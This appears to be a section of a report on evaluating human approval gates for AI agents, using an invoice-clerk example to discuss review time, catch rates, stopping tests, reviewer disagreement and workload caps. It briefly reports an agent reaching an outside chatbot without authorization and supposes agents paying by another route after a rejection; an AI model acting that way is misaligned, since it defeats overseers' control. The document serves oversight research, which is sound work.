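### Time available and time needed

The simplest test uses arithmetic and can show that careful review is impossible. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that face a flood of AI-written submissions, states the requirement as

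*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. At 250 requests a day, the clerk can review 64 percent of them properly, or give each of them less than two minutes.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that giving reviewers less time changes their decisions. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

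To apply the test, the company needs a realistic figure for *L*, which it can get by timing a competent person who checks a sample of invoices thoroughly. It can then compare this figure with the clerk's times. The median can hide rushed approvals. If 51 of 100 reviews last at least three minutes, the median is at least three minutes, even if she approved the other 49 in two seconds each. Long times don't prove that she checked carefully either, because a request may stay open while she is at lunch. A record of whether she opened the invoice and the purchase order is harder to misread.

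A clerk who has enough time may still use it poorly, so a gate that passes this test still needs the others. There is little need to run them if the gate fails badly, because the clerk has too little time for real oversight.

### Whether a rejection stops the action

A company should test whether its "reject" button stops payments, rather than assume that it does. It can have the clerk reject a harmless test payment and then check whether the money left the bank account. It should repeat the test when the clerk is slow to answer, when the payment software restarts, and when the agent has a second way to pay.

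Testers need to watch the account for more than a day, because the agent may find another way to make the same payment. Pistillo and colleagues note that automated blocks usually stop only one action at a time.

To test oversight of work already under way, the company should measure the time from the agent's action to the moment someone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent found an unauthorized way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. A report that covered only the time to review would have left out that delay and made the response look excellent.

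*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular drills in which people actually halt the system and record how long it takes. A drill at a quiet moment with the right staff present will probably understate how long a real halt would take, so some drills should happen at night or without warning.

### Combining the results

Two of these measurements determine most of what the gate achieves:

share of errors stopped = share of errors sent to a person × catch rate

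Agent A sends its clerk 90 percent of its mistakes, and Agent B sends 10 percent. If each clerk catches 40 percent of the mistakes they see, A's gate stops 18 of 50 mistakes (36 percent) and B's stops 2 of 50 (4 percent). Yet both clerks handle 100 requests a day and approve most of them. If they reject no correct payments, A's clerk approves 82 and B's approves 98.

If some rejected actions happen anyway, the formula needs a third factor, the share of rejected actions that stay blocked. For example, if one rejected payment in ten goes through by another route, A's gate stops about 16 mistakes instead of 18.

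The audits supply the first factor, the share of errors that reach a person. If they find that 5 percent of B's 900 unseen payments are wrong, that makes 45 errors a day. If a thorough recheck of B's 100 requests finds another five, the gate sends a person 5 of the 50 errors. A perfect clerk would raise the number B catches from 2 to only 5, so B's company should start by changing which payments reach her.

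Real systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

Multiplying the two factors can still give too high a result, because the catch rate for planted mistakes may not apply to the agent's own. A forged invoice that fools the agent may fool the clerk for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio to measure this shared blind spot between a system and its checker. Suppose the clerk misses 20 percent of planted mistakes, but a recheck of her whole queue shows she missed 60 percent of the agent's own. The ratio is 3, and the catch rate to use is 40 percent, not 80. The paper recommends measuring the ratio again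 whenever the model changes.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws across all of an agent's activity and counting how many get past the monitors and the people. The invoice company could send wrong invoices to the agent itself and see how many end in a payment order. This tests the whole system, including the agent's own ability to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show which part failed.

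### When people disagree about what to reject

All these tests except the timing and stopping ones assume that someone knows which requests are wrong. Reasonable people disagree about many requests, and in those cases a low catch rate could just mean that the reviewer and the tester have different standards.

The disagreement can be large. Pochampally reports that the three students who labeled DelegationBench's scenarios all agreed on only about half of them. On the rest, they split two to one 70 times and all chose differently 7 times. Their agreement across the four possible responses was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Pochampally compared each student with the other two, the match was between 74 and 80 percent. A reviewer who scored 77 percent on such a test might be about as good as the people who wrote the answers.

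Turan's three reviewers, all simulated by a language model, reached similar agreement (0.52) on the 125 coding-agent actions. The cautious and compliance-focused reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the cautious and pragmatic ones agreed less (0.42). These figures show how much a model's labels depend on the attitude it adopts, but not how much human reviewers would disagree.

Questions of fairness are even harder to test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes an AI that picks candidates for job interviews. Ten women and ten men apply, and it invites three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which could count as unfair under a standard set by the software's provider. But inviting one more woman would remove the difference, so a sensible overseer might see no unfairness. Planting this case in a test would measure whether the overseer accepts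 the provider's standard.

This objection limits what a score can mean, but a company can still measure whether reviewers are paying attention. The DelegationBench students agreed completely on half of the scenarios, and a reviewer who isn't reading will do badly on clear cases too. The company can limit the planted requests to ones that several informed people independently judged wrong. The resulting catch rate applies to clear mistakes and probably overstates how often reviewers catch subtle ones.

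The company can send disputed requests to two reviewers each and see how often they disagree. Turan found that reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept. The finance director should decide that and can turn the decision into a written rule, rather than leaving it to each clerk. Turan also accepts that the problem disappears where the truth eventually comes out. An invoice clerk's decision can be checked against whether the boxes arrived, so disagreement is a much weaker excuse for her than for someone who moderates posts or screens job applicants.

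### Capping the workload

If reviewers get worse as their queues grow, the company can use the test results to limit the queue. Naito proposes that, for each type of task, an institution plot workload against errors such as missed defects and approvals it later reverses. The institution would then keep the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise, and plant mistakes from time to time to check that the limit still works.

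The cap applies to time actually spent on review. An office might allow its examiners 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished work over to the next week. If the work is harder than expected, the examiners complete fewer items instead of rushing. This protects the quality of each review but doesn't prevent a backlog, which will grow without limit if more work keeps arriving than the cap allows. Naito sees this as an advantage over the usual arrangement, because people can see a long queue and argue about it, while a gradual loss of attention is easy to miss.

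Suppose the clerk catches 60 percent of wrong payments when she reviews 100 requests a day, but only 35 percent when she reviews 150. If each queue contains about 40 wrong payments, as in the earlier example, she would catch about 24 at 100 requests and 14 at 150. A cap of 100 would therefore stop about ten more mistakes a day, provided that she gets the most doubtful payments and the software holds the rest.

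The proposal is theoretical, and Naito hasn't calibrated the capacity limit on real reviewers. Finding the point where errors begin to rise may take a lot of data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 50 percent, the company would need nearly 400 planted mistakes at each workload. At one a day, each workload would take about a year and a half to test. Ten clerks could do it in eight weeks if they are similar enough for the company to combine their results. Busy days may also bring harder invoices, so the company should vary the workload at random instead of comparing the end of the month with the middle.

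A cap is riskier where people review actions that have already happened. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them would take about two years, and the agents could keep acting in the meantime. An overloaded company would have to pause the agents as well as limit its reviewers' workload.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that reviewers with limited attention audit a random sample of actions instead, while the agent acts alone within strict limits. Its hypothesis, still to be tested, is that at high volume this catches more mistakes than requiring approval for every action. That is plausible. A tired reviewer who checks every action might catch 5 percent of mistakes, while one who checks a random tenth and catches 60 percent of the mistakes there would find 6 percent of the total. However, an approval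 gate stops a mistaken payment before the money leaves, whereas an audit finds it afterward, when the money has to be recovered.
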